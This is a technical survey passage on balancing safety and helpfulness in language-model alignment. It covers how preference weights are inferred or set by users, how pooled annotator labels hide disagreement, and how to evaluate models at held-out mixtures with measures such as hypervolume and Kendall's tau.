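Some systems ask the user nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to read a prompt and predict suitable weights for it. To create its training targets, they take the answer that annotators preferred, score it on each quality, and turn the scores into weights. For two qualities, the rule amounts to

$$\frac{w_s}{w_h} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_s - r_h}{\tau}\right)$$

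where $r_s$ and $r_h$ are the preferred answer's scores and τ, which they set to 0.1, controls how extreme the weights become. They reason that annotators prefer an answer because it strikes a good balance, so its scores should reveal which qualities mattered.

But annotators may prefer an answer that scores high on a quality for some other reason. Suppose they prefer an answer with 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness to one with 0.95 and 0.3. They gave up a little safety for much more help, which by the threshold formula implies a $w_s$ below 0.86. The rule uses only the preferred answer's scores and sets $w_s$ to 0.95. At that weight, the rejected answer has the higher blended reward, 0.92 against 0.89.

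The rule's weights can also change when the scores change in ways that leave every choice the same. Adding 0.1 to all safety scores multiplies the odds by 2.7. If the annotators prefer the careful answer about the locked door, the rule weights safety and helpfulness equally with the original scores. Tripling the helpfulness scores makes it give safety almost no weight, although the choices then imply a safety weight of at least 66.7%. Before using the rule, a developer would have to put the scores on a common scale with a common zero, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide either.

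Even so, the predicted weights improved results on general benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on four qualities, none of them safety. GPT-4o judged it the winner in 63.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while a model trained with equal fixed weights won 44.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, their length-corrected win rates were 50.35% and 44.83%. In a separate experiment on harmlessness and helpfulness, a version that takes weights in its input scored higher on both than Rewards-in-Context did at an equal setting.

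These tests measured the quality of the answers, not whether the predicted weights matched what anyone wanted. The paper's theorem doesn't show that they match either. Its lower bound on the loss is smaller for predicted weights than for fixed ones, but that doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The theorem also assumes that each prompt has one correct set of weights. Two people who ask the same question get the same mixture, so the method suits a default setting better than a personal one.

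A system can also move away from a weight that the user has set. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, start from the user's weights and adjust them as the model writes, shifting weight to whichever quality the text so far has neglected. For safety and helpfulness, their formula gives

$$\frac{w^*_s}{w^*_h} = \frac{w_s}{w_h}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{R_s - R_h}{\tau}\right)$$

where $R_s$ and $R_h$ estimate how well the text already serves each quality and τ sets how firmly the system holds to the user's setting. At 80/20, a lead of τ for safety changes the weights in force to about 60/40, and a lead of 2τ changes them to about 35/65. This helps a user whose lesser wishes would otherwise go unmet. A user who chose 80/20 because they wanted safety to lead would get less of what they asked for precisely when the answer was safe.

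### Labels that hide who wanted what

Estimating one person's weights requires knowing which choices were theirs. Many preference datasets pool the choices of all their annotators, so the reward model must give one score to an answer that different people valued differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator was and which quality they had to judge.

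"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that standard Bradley-Terry training combines preferences across hidden context using a voting rule called the Borda count. Given enough training data that covers all pairs of answers equally, the reward model ranks answers by their average probability of winning against the others. This can differ from ranking them by their average value to the people concerned.

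Suppose 60% of annotators put a weight of 0.2 on safety, the other 40% put 0.9 on it, and everyone picks the answer with the higher blended reward. For the locked-door question, with the careful answer at 0.6 on both scores:

| | Refusal | Careful answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value to the 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average value | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
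| Comparisons won | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The careful answer has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks the full answer first, with a fitted score about 0.27 above the careful one. Optimisation then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best model under the KL penalty gives the full answer 93% of the time, although four in ten annotators think it is the worst of the three.

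Annotators in the minority could gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than half of the safety-minded ones claimed to prefer the careful answer to the refusal, the careful answer would win more comparisons than the full one, and they would get their second choice instead of their last. The Borda count is known to be vulnerable to this kind of tactical voting.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

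More data of the same kind can't correct this. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons that omit the hidden context, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. The damage comes from systematic differences between groups. The reward model generally ranks answers correctly when hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

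Their experiment used the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels and one on both together without saying which was which. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one:

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
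|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful reply higher about a quarter of the time. Because it is a reward model, these results indicate what a chatbot would learn from it, not how often a finished chatbot would fail.

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where hidden context makes people's judgements conflict, and a developer can optimise its low end. In the better of two versions, this reduced the share of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no change in accuracy on helpfulness. But optimising the low end makes the model more cautious with every user, including those who asked for less caution. If annotators disagree about a careful answer, it could score lower than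 a refusal that none of them strongly dislikes.

Separate reward models for safety and helpfulness avoid this confusion between the two qualities, but the safety score still hides disagreement about what counts as safe. To reveal that disagreement, the dataset has to record who made each choice. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous participant and a detailed profile, so researchers can fit personal weights to it.

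### What people say and what they choose

PRISM can also be used to compare what people say they want with what they choose. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 people.

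Survey respondents rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 on average and the importance of safety at 80.5. Scaled to sum to 100%, these averages become 53% and 47%, but they are not preference weights, because someone can rate both qualities at 90 and still want safety to take priority whenever they conflict. The survey suggests that people differ more about safety, since the standard deviation of its ratings was 25.1, compared with 14.3 for helpfulness.

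Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities matched their choices. They measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. People who said a quality was more important relative to the others did not clearly give its feature more weight in their ratings (the average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08). Cautious phrases had almost no effect on ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised ratings by 5.56 points, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points.

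The mismatch came partly from the measurements, because cautious phrases didn't make people perceive an answer as safer either. The researchers then measured how strong other participants had found the answer's model on each quality. People who prioritised a quality rated models with a reputation for it higher, by an average of 0.93 points. Matching each priority with the wrong quality removed the effect. So stated priorities give some real information about choices, but not much, since the ratings within a typical conversation spanned 52 points.

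People's concrete requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length in later ones, but their ratings of abstract priorities didn't. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. By analogy, a developer may learn more about how much weight someone gives safety from a remark such as "stop telling me to see a doctor" than from a slider marked "safety". Such remarks may be rare, though. The researchers' text search found complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3% of participants, although it missed many indirect requests.

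Shenfeld and colleagues also found choices more useful than descriptions. PRISM participants had written down how they wanted an AI model to behave, and answers based on these instructions beat untailored ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, language models stood in for the participants in both the choices and the final judgements, so the results are stronger evidence about simulated people than about real ones.

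What people want also depends on the request. In PRISM conversations about controversial topics, participants penalised refusals and disclaimers less, and cared less about relevance to the prompt, than in other conversations. Someone might want plain facts about their own medication but more caution in answers for their children. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024), which presents another method for learning weights from chosen comparisons, acknowledges that the method assumes one fixed profile across all tasks. Dropping that assumption takes more data, since fifteen comparisons spread over five kinds of request leave only three for each. A compromise is to predict a default mixture from the kind of request, as Preference Orchestrator does, and let a few personal choices adjust it.

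People can also choose against their own interests. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people overestimated how factual confident answers were and preferred answers that agreed with their own views. A weight fitted to such choices would predict later choices well but still steer the user towards flattering mistakes. Asking users again after they have acted on the advice would help, but PRISM's ratings, like most preference data, come from the conversation.

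### Who sets the safety weight when others bear the harm

Even a perfect measurement of which mixture a user wants would not settle whether the user should get it. Someone who wants blunt advice about a risky climb bears most of the risk, but instructions for opening a locked door may harm the person who lives there, who has no say in the mixture.

The case for user control rests on knowledge and fairness. A user who asks how to open a locked door knows whether it is their own, while the developer sees only the prompt. People also disagree about acceptable risk, as the spread of the PRISM safety ratings suggests, so a single setting would impose some people's caution on others. A developer's caution also harms users when it leads to over-refusal, as with a nurse who can't get a dosage or a tenant who can't get into their flat.

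The argument weakens when the user's weight leaves out other people's losses. Suppose a user's $w_s$ is 1/3, which reflects only harm to the user, and the careful answer scores 0.6 on both qualities. The full answer then ranks first. If half of the expected harm falls on others, counting it doubles the odds of safety against helpfulness to 50/50, and the careful answer ranks first. If nine tenths falls on others, the odds rise tenfold, to 83/17, and the refusal ranks first. No single adjustment to a user's weight would be right for every request, because the share of harm that falls on others varies.

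Letting users choose their own safety setting also concentrates those who mean harm at the lowest one. Suppose one user in a thousand means harm and always picks the lowest setting, and 5% of everyone else picks it too. About 2% of the people at that setting then mean harm, twenty times the share among all users. The other 98% may be locksmiths, novelists or people who dislike warnings. Whether to offer the setting depends on how bad the worst requests could be, since 2% may be acceptable for lock-picking but far too high for biological weapons.

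A developer can protect outsiders by setting a floor on the safety score, without knowing each user's intentions. But developers have reason to set the floor too high, because they may be held publicly responsible for a harmful reply, while few people hear about a needless refusal. Putting the floor to a vote would bring back the Pell Grant problem, because a harmful answer may badly hurt a small number of people, who could be outvoted. Giving extra weight to strong feelings is not a simple solution, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

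*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes a compromise between personal control and a uniform rule. Its framework, CoSA, trains a model to follow a "safety config", a written description of what a deployment allows, which can change without retraining. The researchers recommend that only authorised users have direct access to the model and that any config change be reviewed. A studio writing a crime game could then get approval for violent dialogue but not for instructions for real weapons.

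A written policy can draw that distinction, while a weight applies the same trade-off to every kind of harm. Reviewers can also check facts that a prompt can't establish, such as whether an applicant runs a locksmith's school. But individuals still depend on the default, because someone locked out of their flat at midnight can't apply for a config the way a company can.

A developer can combine the three approaches by separating harms according to who bears them. Users could set the weight for risks that are mainly their own, reviewed policies could cover professional exceptions, and floors could cover serious harm to others. But many requests are hard to sort this way. A question about lethal doses may come from a worried parent, a nurse, a person in crisis or a poisoner, and an answer that is safe to give the first two would be dangerous to give the others.

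## How to test a model on mixtures it was not trained on

A user whose choices imply a weight of 73% on safety may need a mixture that the model was not trained on. A developer can request 73% safety and 27% helpfulness and score the answers, but the result depends heavily on the scorer. If the developer uses the safety reward model from training and it overrates refusals, it will overrate them at this mixture too, and the developer will not see the problem.

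### What a developer can hold out

A test can hold out weights, reward models, pairs of qualities or prompts, and each choice can expose a different kind of loss:

| Held out | What the test can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights between trained ones | Poor interpolation | Errors in the training scorers |
| Weights outside the trained range | Weights that stop having an effect, or have too much | Errors in the training scorers, which may be larger on unusual answers |
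| Reward models | Goodhart losses from errors peculiar to the training scorers | Goodhart losses from errors that both sets of scorers share |
| Pairs of qualities | A response to weights that works for only one pair | Errors in the scorers for the new pair |
| Prompts | Behaviour that suits only the training questions | Scorer errors that extend to the new prompts |

He and colleagues trained MOC at eleven settings, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and then requested percentages drawn at random. They describe this as a test of interpolation, because training included both extremes and every possible mixture therefore lay between trained ones. A model such as MAESTRO, which draws its training weights from a continuous range, needs a different test. Almost any exact percentage is new to it, but a request for 73% is barely different from what it has seen if training included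 72.9% and 73.2%. To test it on new mixtures, the developer would have to exclude a whole interval, such as 60% to 75%, from training.

To test outside the trained range, a developer could train a model on safety weights from 20% to 80% and then request 95%. The model might treat 95% like 80%, or it might overshoot and write replies that are mostly warnings. The training scorer is unreliable on such replies because of extremal Goodhart.

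A held-out reward model gives more direct evidence of a Goodhart loss. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's unchanged answers with a new reward model for each quality, so any change in the results had to come from the scorers. If the training scorer's errors were random noise or an accident of its training, the new scorer is unlikely to repeat them. But the two may make the same errors if they learned from the same annotators, or from people who followed similar instructions.

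The choice of scorer can change the conclusion. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) scored six versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the reward models used in training and with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On the training score for harmlessness, a version trained on a single quality came last with −1.23, well below Rewarded Soups with −0.09. DeepSeek rated the two at 8.47 and 8.33 out of ten, too small a difference to mean much on 500 test prompts. Either scorer could be wrong, but a developer with only the training scores would have seen a large safety gap that does not appear in DeepSeek's ratings.

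Asking a model to mix a new pair of qualities tests whether it has learned to follow weights in general. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instructions at the start of the prompt to request mixtures of humour and helpfulness. They compared it with the base model, given the same instructions, and with a model trained on the new pair. If the first model scores high on humour, it is unlikely to be exploiting the humour scorer, because its training never tried to raise that score. Its helpfulness score is less trustworthy because helpfulness was a training target in both pairs.

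New prompts are useful only if the developer has not used them to choose settings. Lee and colleagues tuned two of the rival methods on a separate part of the data. They also left out one step of another method, Bone Soups, because its released code tuned that step on examples that overlapped with the training set.

The mix of test prompts also determines which errors can appear. If every prompt is a dangerous request, refusing is always correct, so the test can't reveal that a safety scorer overrates refusals. A test set that includes harmless questions is therefore more informative for detecting Goodhart losses. Lee and colleagues, who found a scorer with this flaw, regard BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful.

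### Measures for a set of mixtures

Suppose a test requests $n$ mixtures. Let $J_i = (S_i, H_i)$ be the average safety and helpfulness scores of the answers to request $i$, and let $b_i = w_s S_i + w_h H_i$ be their blended reward under the requested weights. Lee and colleagues use four measures:

$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{area}\Big(\bigcup_i\,[r_0, J_i]\Big), \qquad \mathrm{IP} = \frac1n\sum_i b_i, \qquad \mathrm{MSR} = \min_i b_i, \qquad \mathrm{PGAP} = \max_i b_i - \min_i b_i$$

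Hypervolume (HV) is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a reference point $r_0$ to each outcome, or the volume if there are more than two qualities. The inner product (IP) is the average blended reward over all requests. The minimum scalarised return (MSR) is the lowest blended reward at any mixture, and the preference gap (PGAP) is the difference between the highest and lowest blended rewards. Higher is better for HV, IP and MSR, and lower is better for PGAP.

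He and colleagues also check whether the outcomes come in the requested order. They turn each outcome into an angle $a_i$, which grows as the outcome leans towards safety, and compare the order of the angles with the order of the requested safety weights using Kendall's tau:

$$a_i = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\frac{H_i - H_0}{S_i - S_0}, \qquad \tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac12 n(n-1)}$$

Here $(S_0, H_0)$ is the reference point, $N_c$ is the number of pairs of requests whose outcomes are in the right order, and $N_d$ is the number in the wrong order. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 complete reversal. Their measure of diversity is the mean pairwise distance between outcomes, which with ordinary straight-line distance is

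$$\mathrm{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert J_i - J_j\rVert$$

Suppose a model's safety and helpfulness scores are (0.1, 1.0) when $w_s$ is 0, (0.6, 0.6) when it is 0.5, and (1.0, 0.1) when it is 1. Measured from the origin, the rectangles cover 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.44. If we swap the answers to the last two requests, the hypervolume is still 0.44, because it ignores which request produced which outcome. But the user who asked only for safety now gets 0.6, although the model can deliver 1.0. The table also includes a model that ignores the weights and always scores 0.6 on both qualities:

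| Measure | Original | Answers swapped | Weights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Inner product | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Preference gap | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The model that ignores the weights has the best preference gap and ties for the best minimum return. Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap can mean a model is ignoring the weights, so they read the gap together with the minimum return and the front. In this example the minimum return doesn't help, so a developer would need to look at the outcomes.

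The original model's preference gap of 0.4 isn't a fault either. Its lowest blended reward is 0.6, for the user who asked for a 50/50 mixture, but neither of its other two outcomes would be better for that user. The gap also depends on where each score's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every safety score changes the model's blended rewards from 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0 to 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The user who asked only for helpfulness now gets the lowest reward, and the gap has grown from 0.4 to 1.0.

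Hypervolume depends on the reference point. Removing the balanced outcome lowers the original model's hypervolume by 57% when the reference point is the origin, but by only 7% when it is (−1, −1), so a distant reference point gives the extreme outcomes more weight. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst scores that any method obtained. Adding a very poor method to the comparison can therefore change every other method's hypervolume.

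Adding mixtures to a test can also raise the hypervolume, but can never lower it. He et al. report 10.22 for MOC and 3.745 for MODPO, but they trained MODPO only at 50/50, while MOC covered eleven settings. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of outcomes rather than their quality. They caution that their hypervolumes for trained and untrained weights are not comparable, because the untrained weights were random and do not span the whole front.

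Kendall's tau doesn't measure the size of the changes. Outcomes of (0.59, 0.61), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.61, 0.59) get a perfect tau, though no user would notice the difference between them. A perfect order is also weak evidence if the test has few mixtures, since it would occur by chance one time in six with three mixtures and one time in 120 with five. Mean pairwise distance does measure size, but it can increase even when the outcomes get worse. Replacing the balanced outcome with (0, 0), which is neither safe nor helpful, raises the mean distance from 0.85 to 1.09.

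Tan and colleagues also use preference compliance, the cosine of the angle between the requested weights and the scores obtained. This measure treats the percentages as proportions of the result and has the same drawback as target scores. For an 80/20 request, an answer that scores 1.0 on both safety and helpfulness has a compliance of only 0.86, while one that scores 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness has a compliance of 1. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted way to measure how well answers match a requested mixture, which makes it hard to tell success from overfitting to the reward models.

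### Comparison with a directly trained model

These measures don't show whether a poor result at a new mixture was avoidable, but training a second model only at that mixture can. Suppose a conditioned model asked for 75/25 scores 0.70 for safety and 0.40 for helpfulness, a blended reward of 0.625. A second model, trained only at 75/25 with the same reward models and KL penalty, scores 0.85 and 0.45, a blended reward of 0.75. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the difference of 0.125, since the second model did better on both. The conditioned model probably scored lower because it had to cover many mixtures or because it interpolated badly.

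Lee and colleagues point out that the largest such difference across the tested mixtures is a lower bound on a conditioned model's worst shortfall from the best achievable reward. The true worst shortfall may be larger, because the directly trained model may itself be below the optimum and the worst mixture may be untested. In their experiments, one direct run took about as much compute as training MAESTRO, so comparisons at three held-out mixtures would take about three times as much.

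A check that takes less work uses only the conditioned model's own answers. The developer calculates the blended reward at 75/25 for its answers to the 70/30 and 80/20 requests. If either set scores higher than the answers to the 75/25 request, the model could have done better by repeating its answers to a neighbouring request. This check catches the swapped answers in the earlier example, where the answer to the 50/50 request scores 1.0 for safety and the answer to the safety-only request scores 0.6. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the model's answers are good, because the answers to all the requests may be poor.

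A conditioned model that matches a directly trained one can still have a Goodhart loss, since both learned from the same scorers. The directly trained model may even have the larger loss, because it was trained only to raise a single blend. Suppose it scores 0.75 on the training scorers and the conditioned model scores 0.625, but on held-out scorers it gets 0.60 and the conditioned model gets 0.65. Its lead in the first comparison then probably came from exploiting errors in the training scores. The conditioned model is the better choice, but a developer who used only the training scorers would have picked the other one.

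### Miscalibration and side effects

A model can miss a request by changing the requested quality too much or too little, or by changing something else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call these errors miscalibration and side effects. They represent a text as a list of measured qualities. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ what the user wants and $\hat z$ what the model produces, and let $d = z^* - z_0$ be the requested change. Then

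$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^* - \hat z)\cdot d|}{\lVert d\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0\rVert}$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of the error at right angles to the requested change.

Suppose an answer scores 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for length, and the user wants safety raised to 0.8 with no change in length. The model's new answer scores 0.7 for safety and 0.65 for length. Miscalibration is 0.5, because the model made half of the requested change. The side-effect measure is 0.83, because most of the change was in length. It is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so it is 0 when the model changes only what the user asked for and 1 when none of the change is in the requested direction.

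Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed rules to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so that errors in a learned scorer could not be mistaken for failures of steering. The main test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each, and each goal specified changes to three of the four qualities. They sampled goals evenly, so requests that are rare in real chats, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as common ones.

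Larger models were better calibrated but still had strong side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the smallest side effects of the Llama models, with a median of 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual changes. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends. Some of the miscalibration was to be expected because the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much", which don't correspond to exact amounts.

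More detailed prompts, including instructions to change nothing else, did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better, which shows that the models could produce suitable texts but rarely did so on the first try. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning did about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained.

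These models were not trained to follow preference weights, so the results don't show how well a model conditioned on those weights would do. The method also needs a target, and a request for 80/20 doesn't specify one. A developer could use the scores of a model trained directly at 80/20 as the target $z^*$, and the conditioned model's scores at 50/50 as $z_0$. The list of qualities could then include honesty or length, which the blended reward leaves out.

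Chang and colleagues assume the target is achievable. If a user wants more safety with no loss of helpfulness and no such answer exists, their measure would count a genuine trade-off as a side effect. Using a directly trained model's scores as the target avoids this, because that model has already achieved them. But safety has no simple rule like a word count, so measuring it brings back the problem of scorer error.

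### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Choose the test mixtures before training. Keep an interval of weights out of training and test several points inside it. To test extrapolation, train another version on a narrower range and request mixtures outside it. Test every method on the same mixtures.
2. Train a separate model directly at two or three of the held-out mixtures, with the same starting model, reward models and KL penalty.
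3. Collect new prompts that include dangerous requests, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks. Use a different set of prompts to choose settings.
4. Save each model's answers and score the same text with both the training reward models and held-out ones. The held-out scorers should have learned from different annotators.
5. Ask people to judge a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Include answers on which the scorers agree, because a shared error can make them agree. If people prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level.
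6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Lee and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five. Generating new answers from one trained model doesn't show how much the result would vary if the developer trained it again.
7. Report safety and helpfulness separately at every mixture, for each set of scorers and for the human judges. Include the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the average length of the answers. Any summary measure should come with its reference point and the list of mixtures behind it.

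## What tests on held-out mixtures have found

Rewarded Soups trains one model for each quality and averages the finished models, so it never trains on any mixture between the extremes. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared it with CLP, which trains on mixtures sampled from the whole range. The comparison shows that training only at the extremes can give worse results.

### Averages of models trained at the extremes

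In most of the experiments, models with 220 million parameters wrote summaries of articles. One score measured factual consistency and favoured short summaries. The other two measured similarity to a reference summary and overall quality, and favoured longer, more descriptive summaries. None of the scores concerned safety, but the tension between brevity and detail is similar to the one between safety and helpfulness.

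With two scores at a time, CLP mostly did better than Rewarded Soups on both. With all three, the researchers tested 13 settings of the weights. Rewarded Soups did better at the three extremes, where all the weight is on one score and it uses the model trained for that score. CLP does worse there because it divides its training among many mixtures. At the ten settings in between, the version of CLP that copies every parameter consistently did better.

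Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model from Google, compare summaries of 2,000 articles. They asked it to pick the more concise summary when the weights were 80/20 in favour of factual consistency, and the higher-quality one when they were 20/80. CLP's win rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than Rewarded Soups', and a smaller version of CLP that copies only the attention layers led by 9.5 points. Each question covered only the more heavily weighted quality, so a model could win on conciseness by dropping content that the other 20% of the weight was meant to protect.

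A toy problem in the same paper shows how averaging can fail completely. Three answers to a single prompt, A, B and C, score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two measures. At any weight between 25% and 75%, C has the highest blended reward. But a model trained on one score always gives A, a model trained on the other always gives B, and no combination of their output probabilities can produce C. At 50/50, any such combination has a blended reward of 0.5, a third less than C's. In the paper's experiment, CLP found C but Rewarded Soups did not. With a KL penalty, exact mixing could recover C, as it recovered the careful answer to the cleaning-products question.

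CLP had trained on weights sampled from the whole range, so the intermediate settings were new only to Rewarded Soups. The study is good evidence that training on intermediate mixtures helps, but it doesn't test CLP on a mixture excluded from its training.

### Reuse of models trained at nearby weights

Averaging should lose less when the two models' mixtures are similar. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weight. Using PKU-SafeRLHF data, they trained Alpaca-7B at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the rest of the weight on harmlessness. They then tried to serve five new weights either by using the nearest trained model (the one with the lower weight in a tie) or by merging the LoRA adapters of the two neighbours. For comparison, they trained a model directly at each new weight.

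Two scorers from the Safe RLHF project rated answers to about 700 prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In the table, each cell gives helpfulness first (higher is better) and then harm (lower is better):

| Helpfulness weight | Trained directly | Nearest model | Merged neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
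| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 6.81 / 12.42 |

Tsoi and Dönmez judge each shortcut by its distance from the directly trained model. Using the nearest model gave a mean gap of 1.06 in helpfulness and 2.32 in harm, while merging gave 1.11 and 1.18. These means exclude the 0.5 target because a coarser set of three models, used for comparison, already included the direct model for that target. Choosing the nearest of those three gave larger gaps, 2.01 in helpfulness and 2.79 in harm.

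The nearest model did worst at a helpfulness weight of 0.1, where the tie rule selected the model trained only on harmlessness. A user who wanted a little help would have got a much safer but much less helpful model. For merging, the gap in helpfulness was largest at 0.9. Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging could not match a model trained directly on the mixture when that model scored outside that range.

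But at four of the five target weights, some reused model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that exact weight. This was true of the nearest model at 0.7 and 0.9, the merged model at 0.3, and, at 0.1, the neighbour trained at 0.2, which scored 0.99 and 2.10. At 0.9, the merged model was 2.06 points more helpful than the directly trained one and only 0.45 points more harmful.

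That result is strange because direct training should do best at its own weight. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the measured gaps. Their confidence intervals for the gap included zero in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest model. They calculated those intervals by resampling prompts, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. They also used different scorers for evaluation than for training, so a model that did best on its training objective might not score highest in the evaluation.

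Tsoi and Dönmez advise training a model directly at a mixture when its exact behaviour there matters. Judging by their scores, a developer who follows this advice should train more than one model at that mixture and compare them. Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging only halfway between neighbouring mixtures, so merging models trained at 80/20 and 60/40 to get 75/25 remains untested.

### MOC's matching rule

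MOC needs no merging, because a single model reads the weights in its prompt. Its training, which He and colleagues describe in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds a rule that the scores should match the requested weights. In outline, it maximises

$$c_1\,(w_s J_s + w_h J_h) \;-\; c_2\,\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, w) - \phi\big)$$

where $J_s$ and $J_h$ are the usual reinforcement-learning objectives for the two qualities, $\bar r$ is the pair of average scores after rescaling, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those scores and the weights. The penalty applies only when that difference exceeds φ, which is 0.1. At each step the algorithm sets the shares $c_1$ and $c_2$, which sum to one, so that the update improves both parts where possible. It estimates them from quantities that training already computes, which keeps the cost close to that of ordinary training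 on one reward.

The effect of the rule depends on the rescaling. A score equal to the running average becomes 1, and each standard deviation above or below it adds or subtracts 0.5. Suppose a model's answers are average on both qualities and the request is 80% safety and 20% helpfulness. The rescaled scores are 1 and 1, the targets are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mean squared difference is 0.34. The penalty pushes both scores down, but it pushes helpfulness four times as hard as safety, toward a target 1.6 standard deviations below average. On its own, the rule would train the model to give worse answers, much like a system that takes target scores, so the blended reward has to counteract it.

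An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows that MOC needs both parts. Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the outcomes matches the order of the requests:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 10.905 | 0.96 |
| Blended reward only | 6.334 | 0.56 |
| Matching rule only | 1.869 | 0.02 |

Eleven requests make 55 pairs to put in order. The full method got one pair wrong, and training on the blended reward alone got 12 wrong. The matching rule by itself gave almost no control, perhaps because it rewards low scores without also rewarding good answers.

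### MOC at weights absent from training

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from HH-RLHF. At the eleven weights used in training, MOC's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.220, compared with 9.257 for Rewards-in-Context and 8.905 for Rewarded Soups. Separate models trained at five weights reached 9.047, but having only five outcomes put them at a disadvantage on this measure.

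For the held-out test, the researchers drew four groups of whole percentages at random and requested those weights from the same trained models. For harmlessness and helpfulness the results were:

| Group | MOC hypervolume | Rewards-in-Context hypervolume | MOC tau | Rewards-in-Context tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.038 | 9.463 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 14.139 | 10.447 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 13.324 | 9.342 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
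| 4 | 15.557 | 9.726 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

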